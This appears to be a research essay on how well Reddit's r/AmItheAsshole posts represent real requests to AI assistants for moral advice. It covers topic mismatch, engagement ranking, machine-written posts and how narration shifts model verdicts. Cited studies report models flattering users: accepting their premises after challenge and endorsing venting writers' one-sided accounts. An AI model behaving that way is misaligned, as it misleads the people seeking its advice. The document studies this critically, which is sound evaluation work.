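*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) sorted conversations by the role that users gave the assistant. Where users treated ChatGPT as an advisor, the leading topics were again health, at 20.8 percent, and finance, at 15.7 percent. Where they treated it as a companion, the leading topics were role-play and mental health. The two studies used different assistants and different definitions of advice, which makes their agreement about health more convincing.

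These shares understate how often moral questions come up. Anthropic assigned each conversation to its most prominent topic, so a user who asked whether to take a job abroad and leave an ill father behind might well count under careers. Moral questions can also arise when a user isn't asking for guidance. If Nora asks for a polite text to Tom, a classifier would probably file it under writing, but the assistant still has to decide how much blame to put in it. In a separate project that Anthropic (2026) described in August, Stanford researchers were given access to data on roughly 250,000 conversations and found that over half involved people giving Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

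### Forum topics beside requests for advice

The available categories overlap only loosely, but the largest ones in each source are different enough that the comparison is still informative.

| Cases | Largest categories |
|---|---|
| Posts on r/AmItheAsshole (Yudkin and colleagues) | Family 21%, office 8.4%, weddings 4.2% |
| Requests to Claude for personal guidance (Anthropic) | Health 27%, careers 26%, relationships 12%, finance 11% |
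| Conversations with ChatGPT as an advisor (*Bowling with ChatGPT*) | Health 20.8%, finance 15.7% |

Health is the largest subject in both sets of requests, but it was on the forum's list of banned topics in 2024, so a health question probably has a selection weight close to zero. Some posts about families will involve an illness, but a post about who should look after a sick mother is a poor substitute for a question about her medication.

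Forum posts about work and money are mostly about quarrels. A typical office post might concern a colleague who takes other people's lunches, whereas an assistant user with a career question may want to know whether to accept an offer. Forum posts about money involve disagreements over who should pay. Anthropic found that high-stakes questions included some about credit card debt, where there may be no other party to blame and the difficulty is financial.

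Even when the subject is the same, people ask different kinds of questions on the forum than they ask assistants. Anthropic's definition of guidance covers questions such as "Should I…?" and "What do I do about…?", which the forum bans as requests for advice. Posts that begin with "WIBTA" come closest because they concern something the poster has not done yet, but the poster still asks only whether the act would be wrong.

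A forum score can still be a useful guide to advice. As the covariance formula implies, the skew matters only if models behave differently on the overrepresented topics. They do for sycophancy, at least, since Anthropic found that its rate varied sharply between domains of guidance. A test set made up almost entirely of items about relationships will give a misleading average for guidance as a whole, even if it measures relationship advice well. For a claim about relationship advice alone, the mismatch in topics would matter much less, though the differences in intensity, clarity and wording would remain.

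### Whether the questions have moved from Reddit to chatbots

Forum posts and requests to assistants might differ because people now ask a chatbot some of the questions they would once have posted. If many people have made this switch, old forum posts would be a better guide to today's requests than new ones.

Studies of this possibility have produced conflicting results. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, list earlier estimates that range from a 25 percent fall in activity on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, to no decline. One study of 17 advice communities on Reddit had reported an 8.3 percent fall. Ibrahim and Zaki thought such figures might reflect trends that began before ChatGPT. They compared the number of posts in the six months from December 2022, just after its release, with the number in the same months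 a year earlier. They used 90 hobby communities as a control, because a chatbot is a poor replacement for sharing a hobby with other people.

In 26 communities where people seek information, including r/legaladvice, r/personalfinance and r/AskDocs, posts rose by 5.1 percent relative to the hobby communities. The rise was not statistically significant, but the data rule out a fall larger than 3.4 percent. Posts to 29 support communities, such as r/relationship_advice, fell by about 2 percent, which was also not significant. Posts fell clearly only in six communities for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, where they dropped by 18.3 percent. Those communities had already been shrinking by about 18 percent a year before ChatGPT existed.

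The result for support communities, which are the closest to r/AmItheAsshole, is harder to interpret. When Ibrahim and Zaki ran the same calculation at 66 earlier dates, these communities gained an average of about 11 percent a year relative to the hobby ones, so ChatGPT could have prevented some growth. But those results ranged from a fall of 17 percent to a rise of 27 percent, so a fall of 2 percent is well within the usual variation.

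Six months is also a short time, and most people had not yet taken up chatbots by May 2023. In a second comparison, of 2021–22 with 2024–25, posts in the information communities rose 24 percent relative to those in the hobby ones. But Google had meanwhile signed a licensing deal with Reddit and begun to put AI summaries above its search results, so the rise is weak evidence about ChatGPT's own effect. Machine-written posts could have hidden a loss of human ones, but the researchers estimated that the machine-written share rose only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the information communities than in the hobby ones.

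The number of requests to assistants is another reason to doubt that many are displaced forum posts. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and 1.9 percent of that is close to 50 million messages a day about relationships and personal reflection. The posts that Yudkin and colleagues downloaded from r/AmItheAsshole average about 420 a day. Even if each conversation takes dozens of messages, ChatGPT's traffic would not change visibly if every one of the forum's posters switched to it. Most of these requests must come from people who would otherwise have asked a friend, searched the web, paid a professional or done nothing. Anthropic found users who said they had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional.

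What people post can change even when the number of posts stays steady. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that some people may now use a model to rule out the easy answers, or to draft a better question, before they post on a forum. If posters on r/AmItheAsshole do the same, its posts from 2025 will contain fewer simple cases and more polished prose than those from 2019, and the same model's scores on the two sets will not be comparable.

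## Drama: how competition for attention shapes what is written and seen

Yudkin and colleagues found a match between forum dilemmas and a national sample, but this leaves open whether the forum's quarrels are more dramatic than most. Competition for attention may select for drama at several points between a quarrel and a test set. For example, readers would probably open a post about a wedding before one about a washing machine.

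"Drama" is too vague to measure as it stands, but researchers could rate at least four parts of it separately.

| Component | How to measure it | A more dramatic version of Nora's quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | What the parties could lose, and whether they could get it back | The noise is about to cost Tom and Nora their flat |
| Emotional intensity | Readers' ratings of the anger or distress in the text | Nora screams at Tom in front of his parents |
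| Norm violation | How severely people from outside the forum condemn the act | Nora cuts the machine's cable |
| Surprise | How unlikely the ending seems to people who have read only the first half | The clothes turn out to belong to Nora's boyfriend |

High stakes, strong feelings, gross violations and late twists don't always occur together. A death in the family has high stakes and strong feelings but may involve no wrongdoing, while a colleague who steals a yoghurt breaks a norm but harms almost no one. These features may also affect models differently. A gross violation probably makes a verdict easier to reach and a late twist probably makes it harder, so their effects on an error rate could partly cancel.

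*Morality in the anthropocene* argues that people feel more outrage at immoral acts they learn about online than at those they witness in person, which suggests that the online acts are worse. It compares these acts to fast food, an exaggerated form of something people evolved to seek out. But readers could also be angrier about the same act, because they often have only the account of someone with a grievance, whereas a witness sees both parties.

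Competition for attention can favor drama in three ways. The platform ranks posts, authors learn what succeeds, and researchers may download only the posts with the most votes. Ranking and downloading select among existing posts, but what authors learn can change how they tell a story or whether they tell it at all.

### How Reddit ranks posts

Reddit's older "hot" ranking is public. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, reduces it to

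score = log₁₀(U − D) + A / 45,000

where U and D are the numbers of upvotes and downvotes, and A is the time of posting, in seconds after a fixed date. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the net votes to rank level with one that is 12.5 hours newer. If a wedding post has 2,000 net votes and Nora's has 20, the hundredfold difference is worth 25 hours. Nora's post would rank higher only if she had written it more than a day later.

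The ranking uses the logarithm of a post's net votes, so going from one vote to ten raises the post as much as going from ten to a hundred. Early readers therefore have a lot of influence, and a post's rank depends partly on luck, such as who happened to be online.

Miller also derived a ranking from first principles, for a reader who reloads the page at random and wants new stories that she will like. The result nearly matched Reddit's formula, except that Reddit's does not divide by the total number of votes. Reddit's formula therefore favours posts that attract many votes, even if a large share are negative. A post with 1,000 upvotes and 800 downvotes would rank above one of the same age with 150 upvotes and no downvotes. Divisive posts can therefore rank near the top, although a post with more downvotes than upvotes would sink.

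Less is known about how Reddit ranks posts now. Social Media Today quotes Reddit's announcement of a new "Best" order for the home feed on phones, which uses machine learning and adapts to each user. The old version used votes, the age of posts and the time a user spent in each community.

In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues studied r/popular, a feed that gathers busy posts from most of Reddit and was the same for everyone. They recorded its top hundred posts every two minutes for eleven months in 2022 and 2023, and analysed 10,000 of them. Posts with more than 11 comments in the previous ten minutes had about 11 percent higher odds of moving up by the next recording than similar posts with fewer comments. Posts that rose by at least five places then gained comments about 10 percent faster than similar posts that had not risen. Each effect is modest,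 but they reinforce each other, and the average post stayed in the top hundred for about six hours.

Chan and colleagues also tested whether hostile comments help a post. They found that a larger share of toxic or moderator-removed comments did not move a post up or down, though a very large share raised the odds of staying in the top ten by about 13 percent and made no clear difference further down. A fight in the comments therefore seems to help a post mainly by adding comments. The test did not measure the drama of the post itself, and only about 12 percent of the posts in the sample were plain text, the form that quarrels on r/AmItheAsshole take.

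### Ranking by engagement on Twitter

Better evidence about emotion comes from an experiment on Twitter. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023 and collected two sets of tweets for each user. One set contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown the user, and the other contained the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

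The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the newest ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68 percent of the newest ones. The ranked tweets also expressed more sadness (by 0.22 standard deviations), anxiety (0.23) and hostility towards political opponents (0.24). The results were broadly the same when the language model GPT-4 labelled the tweets instead of users.

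Milli and colleagues also asked users which tweets they wanted to see, since people might simply like angry ones. A timeline built from those answers contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranked one. An upvote on Reddit is more deliberate than some of the behaviour used in Twitter's ranking, such as lingering on a tweet for two minutes, so a ranking by votes alone might be calmer. But comments also raise posts on r/popular, and people often comment in order to condemn.

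Ranking on r/AmItheAsshole probably favours emotional posts too, but less strongly than on Twitter, so Twitter's figures can't be applied to the forum directly. Much of the hostility that Milli and colleagues measured was political, and Twitter predicted what each user would engage with. The forum's bans on revenge and violence remove some of the most dramatic posts before readers can vote on them. Nearly every post that remains describes a conflict, so posts probably differ less in emotion than tweets do, which leaves less variation for ranking to act on.

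### Whether readers favour moral emotion

A ranking by votes and comments favours drama only if readers respond to it. Research on whether they do has focused on "moral contagion", the idea that a message spreads further if it contains words that are both moral and emotional, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion". In 2017 William Brady and colleagues counted such words in tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word was associated with about 20 percent more retweets.

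In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reanalysed the 313,002 tweets and got the same result, with increases of 17 to 24 percent depending on the topic. They then applied the method to six other collections of tweets. Only two showed the effect, and in one of those it disappeared when they controlled for other features of the message and its author, such as the number of followers.

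To show how easily large datasets produce correlations, Burton and colleagues also counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. Tweets with more of these letters tended to be shared more in four of the six collections. In five of the six, the letters predicted sharing better than the moral-emotional words did.

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* with a replication on 849,266 messages, in which each such word was associated with 15 percent more sharing. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories and estimated an increase of 12 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 19 percent. The correlation seems real on average, though smaller than first reported and absent in some collections. But repeating a correlation cannot show that the words cause the sharing, because people who use such words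 may also have followers who share more of everything.

*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* sets out one explanation: people share such messages to reinforce a group identity, the words catch attention, and likes and ranking algorithms amplify both. Group identity probably matters less on r/AmItheAsshole, where most quarrels are between individuals, but strong wording could still catch readers' attention.

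Even then, the 12 percent figure could not apply unchanged to 400-word posts. One such post could easily contain 20 more moral-emotional words than another of the same length, which would imply about 9.6 times as many votes (1.12^20), an implausibly large effect for wording alone.

### What authors learn from success

Reddit users earn karma, a running total based on the votes they receive, and some forums require a minimum amount to post. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed fifteen Reddit moderators for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*. Five of them believed that some people post machine-written text to collect karma quickly, and these five tended to run the largest forums.

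A post on r/AmItheAsshole also receives its verdict as flair, a label that everyone can see. An author who wants vindication may care more about the flair than about the votes. Confessing to something outrageous might get the most votes, but an author who wants a verdict of NTA ("not the asshole") needs a story in which someone else did the outrageous thing.

Posts may reach their largest audiences outside the forum where they first appeared. Reagle describes a TikTok channel with 3.5 million followers on which a synthetic voice reads out Reddit posts, and a YouTube narrator whose videos have 180 million views. Other forums on Reddit collect the most controversial posts or combine a post with its sequels. Some authors post updates because they know people are following the story. Any advertising money presumably goes to the narrators, leaving attention as the original author's main reward.

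It is harder to establish that such rewards change what people write. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* reports that behaviour in four large online datasets fits models of how animals learn from rewards. In an experiment, changing the rate of rewards also changed how long people waited before posting again. These results are about when people post and don't show whether rewards change what they say.

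Brady and colleagues argued in 2021 that feedback such as likes teaches Twitter users to express more outrage. A 2022 study by Gurjar and colleagues, cited by Chan and colleagues, found that users who went viral then posted more often and made their posts more like the viral one.

These effects require the same person to post repeatedly. Someone who posts about a single quarrel from a throwaway account learns nothing from her own results and gains little from the karma, but she can still learn from other people's success. If Nora sees that the forum's most popular posts are about weddings and inheritances, she may decide that a quarrel about a washing machine is not worth posting. Or she may post it but open with the morning she overslept and nearly lost her job, a detail she would have left out in a calmer mood.

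This kind of imitation would be difficult to detect from the forum alone. It would make posts more dramatic whether they received many votes or few, so comparing the two groups could show no difference even if both were far from ordinary life. A researcher could not correct for this by sampling posts at random, because the forum would not contain the undramatic version of Nora's story.

### Taking the most popular posts

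Ranking affects a sample of top posts much more than it affects a download of every post. In *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) tested five models on 847 top-rated posts from r/AmItheAsshole, written between 2018 and 2025, after removing ambiguous and contested cases. Yudkin and colleagues kept 369,161 posts from little more than three of those years, so the 847 are at most about two in every thousand of the forum's posts, and probably fewer.

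When the selection is this strict, even a weak link between votes and drama has a large effect. Suppose that drama and the logarithm of a post's votes both follow bell curves and have a correlation r. If a researcher keeps only the top share of posts by votes, average drama rises by

shift = r × i

standard deviations, where i is the average distance of the kept posts above the mean in votes, also in standard deviations. For the top half of posts i is 0.80, and for the top 0.2 percent it is 3.17. With a correlation of 0.2, keeping the top half would raise average drama by 0.16 standard deviations, while keeping the top 0.2 percent would raise it by 0.63.

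The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but researchers could measure the actual correlation. They could draw several hundred posts at random and several hundred from the top-ranked, hide the votes, and ask people to rate each post for the four components of drama. They could also run the models on both groups to see whether error rates differ between them, which is what matters for the score.

Li and colleagues' results show how much the mix of cases can matter. The forum had found the poster at fault in 454 of their 847 posts, or 54 percent, while none of Yudkin and colleagues' types of dilemma had more than 45.3 percent negative verdicts. Popularity may not explain Li and colleagues' higher share, because removing contested cases also changes the mix, and they may have wanted two groups of similar size.

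The models' majority verdict differed from the forum's on 36.0 percent of posts where the poster was at fault, but on only 9.9 percent of posts where the poster was not. Excluding ties, the models disagreed with the forum on about 24 percent of all posts. If posters had been at fault in only a quarter of cases, the models would have disagreed on about 16 percent.

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, also collected top posts, taking the top 1,000 tagged as needing advice on r/getdisciplined, a forum where people discuss habits and self-control. Three researchers screened the posts, removing those with distressing material, such as self-harm, and those without a usable second comment for comparison. That left 300 posts, from which they drew 50 at random.

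The last step adds no bias, but the first two may work against each other. Selecting popular posts could favour drama, while removing distressing ones excludes many of the posts with the highest stakes. On r/getdisciplined, readers might instead upvote a post because they too have trouble getting out of bed.

Selecting popular posts probably strengthens the main finding in this case. People with experience of giving advice compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the highest-rated human comment and another highly rated one on each post, and preferred the models' replies. A popular post is likely to attract many comments, and the best of two hundred is usually better than the best of three. The human advice was therefore probably better than usual, and the models might have won more easily on posts with few comments.

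### Invented and machine-written posts

An author who wants votes more than a judgment can invent a quarrel. Counting machine-written posts does not show how many are false, because people made up stories long before chatbots existed, and a person with a real quarrel can ask a chatbot to write it up. A moderator of r/changemyview told Lloyd and colleagues about someone who had used ChatGPT only to reach the forum's 500-character minimum. Three moderators mentioned people who used AI to improve their English.

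Moderators are poorly placed to supply either count. The moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2023 had no foolproof way to detect machine-written text and relied on clues. As the study's title suggests, they suspected they were missing a lot. Most of them ran forums about other subjects, such as history, food and cryptocurrency.

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) reports the most extensive measurement of machine-written text, based on running a detector over 2.1 million long posts and 9 million long comments from 51 forums between 2022 and 2024. A text counted as machine-written only if the detector gave a probability of at least 99 percent. The sample included r/AITAH, a forum similar to r/AmItheAsshole, but not r/AmItheAsshole itself. Among the 18 forums the paper classed as social support, which included r/AITAH, the highest share of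 machine-written posts in any quarter was 4.16 percent, on r/tifu, where people confess their blunders, in the second quarter of 2024.

Figures like these are weak evidence of the true share. Lowering the threshold from 99 to 95 percent doubled La Cava and colleagues' overall estimate. They chose the strict threshold to avoid false alarms, and say that real use is likely to be higher. The detector's errors make the problem worse. If s is the true share of machine-written posts, t the share of those that the detector catches, and m the share of human posts that it flags by mistake, then

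flagged share = s × t + (1 − s) × m

Suppose the detector flags 3 percent of posts. If it wrongly flags 3 percent of human posts, there may be no machine-written posts. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of human posts and catches only a fifth of machine-written ones, about 10.5 percent of all posts are machine-written.

Some of La Cava and colleagues' results suggest that false alarms are common in places. The highest quarterly share of posts flagged in any forum was 7.53 percent, on r/socialism in the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only about the last month. The detector also flagged comments posted on r/teenagers before ChatGPT's release. The researchers found that these comments had no punctuation and a lot of repetition, and concluded that earlier software probably wrote them, but teenagers can also write that way themselves. Lloyd and colleagues also cite research in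 which detectors did no better than chance, or tended to mistake the work of non-native English writers for machine text.

How readers vote on these posts matters to anyone who uses votes to choose what to scrape. In most forums, the posts that the detector flagged scored about as well as the rest, and where there was a clear difference, they more often did worse. But on r/AITAH they did better in four quarters, when a flagged post was on average 15 percentage points more likely to outscore a human one than to be outscored by it. Flagged posts also did better in two quarters on r/offmychest, where people unburden themselves, but worse in one quarter on r/tifu.

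If the detector is roughly accurate on r/AITAH, a scrape of the forum's top posts would contain more machine-written text than a random sample. The scrape would not necessarily be more heated, because across the 51 forums, posts flagged as machine-written expressed less conflict and more support than human ones.

### Whether a fictional item is a worse item

There is a good case that it does not matter whether the story in a post really happened. The model has only the text to judge, and so did the readers who supplied the verdict, so the reference answer applies to the story either way. Psychologists have used made-up vignettes for decades. Nora's quarrel is also invented, and it is probably more typical of shared flats than many true posts are.

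One argument against including invented posts in a benchmark is that researchers chose forum posts because nobody had written them as test material. An invented post is close to test material, because its author made it up to get a reaction from the people judging it. The author includes the details that produce that reaction and has no reason to include others. Researchers cannot get the other side of the story, because the other people in it do not exist. Machine-written posts may also be unusually easy for a model if their phrasing and plots resemble its own.

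Whether invented posts are a problem depends on what the benchmark is used for. A researcher can use them without much loss to test whether a model changes its verdict when the other party tells the story. They are less suitable for estimating how often an assistant misjudges people's real disputes, because the number of invented posts about ruined weddings depends on what readers enjoy, not on how often weddings go wrong.

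Even if a detector could find every invented post, removing them would not be enough for that second purpose, because the remaining true stories would still have competed for the same readers. An invented quarrel about a washing machine would be more useful than a true one about a ruined wedding, provided the researcher knew from another source how common each kind of quarrel is.

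## Moral legibility: how the narrator prepares the case for judgment

Whether a story is true or invented, its author has to present it so that strangers can judge it. She names the people involved, puts the events in order, leaves out what she thinks is irrelevant and asks whether she was wrong. Moral legibility is how clearly a text already shows who did what to whom and which facts matter morally. Posts on r/AmItheAsshole are highly legible in this sense because the rules require a question about blame and readers probably skip posts they can't follow.

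Moral legibility is different from drama. "I told our manager that I wrote the summary Priya wrote" is undramatic, but anyone can see the moral question in it. Forty voice messages about a funeral, a missing car and a call to the police are dramatic, but a listener might finish them without knowing who took what from whom.

Moral legibility also differs from adjudicability, the degree to which a short verdict that most judges accept can settle a case. Readers can know exactly what they have to decide and still split evenly. They can also overlook something they would all judge the same way. For example, one line in a long expenses report may show that a consultant billed two clients for the same flight, which everyone would condemn once somebody pointed it out. An agreement filter, which keeps only posts on which most voters agree, removes divided cases but does not change how legible the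 remaining posts are.

### One plan, two texts

Suppose that Nora gives up on talking to Tom and orders a timer plug for the washing machine. On the forum she might write:

> WIBTA if I put a timer on our washing machine without telling my flatmate? I (29F) get up at five. Tom (31M) works late and does his washing at eleven at night. I've asked him to stop, but he says he has no other time. The timer would cut the power from half past ten. He'd think the machine was broken, and he'd probably run out of work shirts.

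To the assistant on her phone she might type:

> do timer plugs work on washing machines? its a bosch, 2 yrs old i think. needs to go off by itself at half 10, cant just use the switch because tom would turn it back on. also what helps with sleep, melatonin gives me a headache

In the post, Nora names the other person, gives the history, admits the secrecy, predicts the harm and asks whether the plan would be wrong. In the message, she asks about a plug and about sleep, and the only moral clue is half a sentence about Tom and the switch. A model could answer both questions correctly and help her deceive her flatmate without detecting that anyone else was involved. A better reply might explain the plug's power rating and add that Tom ought to know about the plug.

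The message could never become a forum item, so its selection weight is zero.

### Noticing before judging

A model that judges Nora's post only has to decide whether the plan is wrong, but a model given the message first has to notice that there is something to decide. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a review for the 2026 AAAI conference, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar call this ability moral sensitivity. They argue that preparing the case is 99 percent of the work, and that the test scores only the remaining one percent. The percentages are rhetorical, but it is hard to dispute that noticing a moral problem comes before judging it, and a high score on judging prepared cases isn't evidence that a model would notice the problem itself.

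The review covers 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. By the reviewers' count, almost all used cases in which someone had already highlighted the relevant facts. Only one, which placed models in interactive scenarios, gave them a raw stream of information. All but one had models give verdicts, while three tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information.

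Fourteen of the papers used cases from real-world sources. In forum posts, the poster prepares the case for judgment instead of the researcher. Researchers who chose forum posts over trolley problems to avoid stating the moral problem in advance therefore only partly succeeded.

The same three philosophers and computer scientists took part in the main experiment on the question, so the review and the experiment are not independent. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) gave six models twelve short moral scenarios from published datasets. The models had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and identify what further information would help. Lay people answered the same questions, and the researchers kept the best lay answer for each scenario. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs.

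On these published scenarios, four of the six models were better than the lay people at picking out the relevant features, and no model was worse on any of the five tasks. The researchers repeated the test with 586 new assessors and twelve new scenarios. To make the scenarios, they chose 30 unpublished narratives and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, and a moral philosopher picked the twelve best. On the new scenarios, no model was better than the lay people at picking out the relevant features, and three were worse.

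The published coefficients imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about 53 percent of comparisons with the lay answers on the old scenarios and 41 percent on the new ones (50 percent would be a tie). Gemini 1.5 Flash would win about 45 percent on the new scenarios, and DeepSeek V3 about 47 percent. No model differed clearly from the lay people in giving reasons or drawing conclusions, which fits the idea that the difficulty lies in noticing.

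But the two sets contained different stories, so the new ones may have been harder in some other way. The published scenarios may also have been in the models' training data. GPT-4o, which rewrote the new scenarios, was one of the models that did not fall behind on them. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people on any task, so either lay people are very good at these tasks or the comparisons are too imprecise to detect differences in skill. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

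A later test from the same university suggests the opposite. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compared eight models' answers to clean cases with their answers to the same cases with irrelevant information added. The additions often changed how many moral features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. This design is cleaner because the underlying case stays the same. But it measures stability, so a model that overlooked the same fact in both versions would still appear stable.

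In both experiments the researchers asked the model for the morally relevant features, which implies that there are some. Neither experiment tests whether a model would notice Tom without that hint in a question about a plug.

### Changing how the story is told

Another way to study the narrator's influence is to change how the same conflict is told. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eleven altered versions of each of their 2,939 posts. They then collected 129,156 verdicts on these versions from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, and compared them with each model's usual verdict on the original. Two reviewers read 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict.

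| Change to the post | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Small edits | A new sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remarks | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| First-person retelling without forum language | "Am I at fault?" in place of "AITA" | 21.3% |
| Third-person retelling | "The main person" in place of "I" | 27.3% |

Over three identical runs, GPT-4.1 gave differing verdicts on about 4 percent of posts and DeepSeek on about 13 percent, so the 7.5 percent rate of changed verdicts after small edits may be ordinary variation. The two retellings, which the researchers group as changes of viewpoint, changed verdicts 24.3 percent of the time on average, clearly more than ordinary variation would explain. In 37.9 percent of the dilemmas, the verdicts stayed the same after the small edits but not after the retellings.

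Who tells the story seems to account for only a small part of the change in the models' verdicts. The original posts were already in the first person, yet retelling them in the first person still changed a fifth of the verdicts. Moving to the third person added only six points. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the loss of the forum's jargon, the rewording or the researchers' new prompt, which had different verdict labels. The design cannot separate these causes.

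The persuasive remarks had smaller effects, and not always the intended ones. When the narrator reported that other people blamed her, the share of verdicts against her rose by 4.3 points. When she insisted that she had done nothing wrong, it rose by 1.9 points.

The researchers also changed the format of the task on 1,200 of the texts. They asked for the verdict first, asked for the explanation first, or moved the instructions to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. These changes add no moral facts, yet the structured formats agreed on only 67.6 percent of verdicts. Even models that reason at length before answering changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts.

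In another format, the closest in the study to ordinary use, the model received only the text. The share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent, and 21 percent contained no verdict. Another model classified these replies, and it overcounted those without a verdict. In a check, it found no verdict in 40 percent of replies, while two human readers found none in 15 to 19 percent. Even so, the models seem to judge mainly when told to. Most of these texts still include a question to the reader about blame, so a message like Nora's would presumably draw even less judgment.

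Verdicts were least stable when the model had at first blamed no one. The paper gives two figures for how often these verdicts changed after the text was altered, 54.0 and 30.2 percent. Both are far above the 8.9 percent for verdicts that blamed the other party. In one post, a man's girlfriend, who gets anxious after caffeine, asks him for Earl Grey, and he asks whether she is sure. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

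The size of the format effect therefore depends on the mix of cases, as the covariance formula predicts. The 1,200 texts contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, while 55.6 percent of the verdicts on the original posts blamed the other party. Verdicts blaming the other party changed at least once across all the formats in 40.5 percent of cases, and the other three kinds did in about 80 percent. The average is about 71 percent when the four kinds are equally common, but would be about 58 percent with the mix found in the original posts. A population with more quarrels in which nobody is to blame would raise it again.

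### Adding irrelevant material

Users' messages often include details irrelevant to the problem, such as Nora's headache. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* tests the effect of such details when they carry some emotion. The researchers collected 30 short texts and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. One text describes a picnic, another a foul smell. They put the texts before cases from three benchmarks, including 250 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, and used the images with only one of the other two benchmarks.

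The effects were largest in small models. In clear-cut choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B chose the decent action by about 30 percentage points on average. On the forum posts, the probability of a given verdict moved by up to 28 points on average, but in no consistent direction across models. Telling a model to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and in some models it made things worse.

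The 28-point figure for the forum posts is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers averaged the size of each change and ignored its direction, so random variation would also produce a positive number. They put the distracting text in the system prompt, whereas a user would mix it into the story. For three of the four model families, they tested versions with three or four billion parameters, and the effects on GPT-4.1 were smaller. However, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a related fault in large models, which often overreact to particular wording but change little where people's judgments shift a great deal.

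### How people word their requests

How much this matters depends on what users type. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) examined 16,447 opening messages from three public chat collections, all from users who wanted help with a decision of their own. They grouped the messages by wording instead of topic and found six styles, which were not sharply separated.

Of the 2,029 messages about relationships and feelings, 46 percent were vague but personal. In one message of this style, taken from the collection as a whole, a 60-year-old who believes they have achieved nothing wonders what they have missed. The message mentions no other person and no act, so it gives readers no basis for assigning blame. Another 22 percent of the relationship messages were open-ended, 13 percent set out detailed requirements, and 7 percent were in a style that is typically long but contains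 little information.

These styles describe how specific a request is, not how morally legible it is. A vague message can still make it obvious who hurt whom. But the figures suggest that people asking a chatbot about a relationship don't usually write the orderly account ending in a question that is standard on the forum.

The models rarely ask for missing facts, either. On the forum, a reader who lacks a fact can answer INFO, and the poster can supply it. In the chats, across all topics, models asked a clarifying question after 11.9 percent of the vague but personal messages and 8.1 percent of the long, uninformative ones, compared with 6.7 percent of ordinary requests. They gave a direct answer to only 19 percent of the long, uninformative messages, compared with 67 percent of ordinary requests.

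Collections of chats have selection effects too. The long, uninformative style made up 16 percent of messages in WildChat but only 2 to 7 percent, depending on the platform, in a collection of conversations that users chose to share. People seem to share the chats in which they expressed themselves well. Baek and colleagues also excluded how-to questions with no personal stake, so their filter might well have removed Nora's question about the plug.

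A user can also build the answer into the request. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 short requests for relationship advice in eight wordings each and put them to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Phrasing a request as a statement, a conditional, a question or a command made no systematic difference. The user's assumptions mattered more, as when a jealous partner adds "I think these feelings are valid" instead of wondering whether to stop feeling that way.

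The evidence for this is uneven. Human raters found that, after the follow-up "Are you sure?", GPT-5 Mini accepted the user's premises in 93 to 99 percent of replies to the self-assured wordings and 60 to 81 percent of replies to the open ones. Its first replies showed no such pattern, and Gemini's were mixed. Choi and colleagues wrote the requests themselves, from themes they found on social media, so the results don't measure how often real users write like this.

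### Users who also tell long, one-sided stories

Many people who turn to an assistant after a quarrel probably write something like a forum post, listing the other person's faults in order and asking whether they themselves overreacted. They are upset, they have time, and no moderator will remove the text for being too long. Forum posts match these users' wording well, and their bias counts in favour of the benchmark, because an assistant also hears only one side. A one-sided story can be highly legible even when the facts it leaves out would change the verdict.

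Some evidence suggests that people write such accounts even where readers aren't asked for a verdict. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) gathered 178,858 Reddit posts by 14,040 people who had posted in both venting and advice forums. They used more all-or-nothing language when venting, by 0.66 standard deviations, and more tentative language when seeking advice. Wording therefore depends on the setting as well as the writer, so someone's forum posts may not reflect how they write to a chatbot.

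In replying to a sample of about 3,000 of these posts, GPT-5.6 endorsed the writer's view of events 0.31 standard deviations more strongly when the writer was venting. The gap was still 0.23 after Chi and colleagues adjusted for length, negative feeling, conflict and topic.

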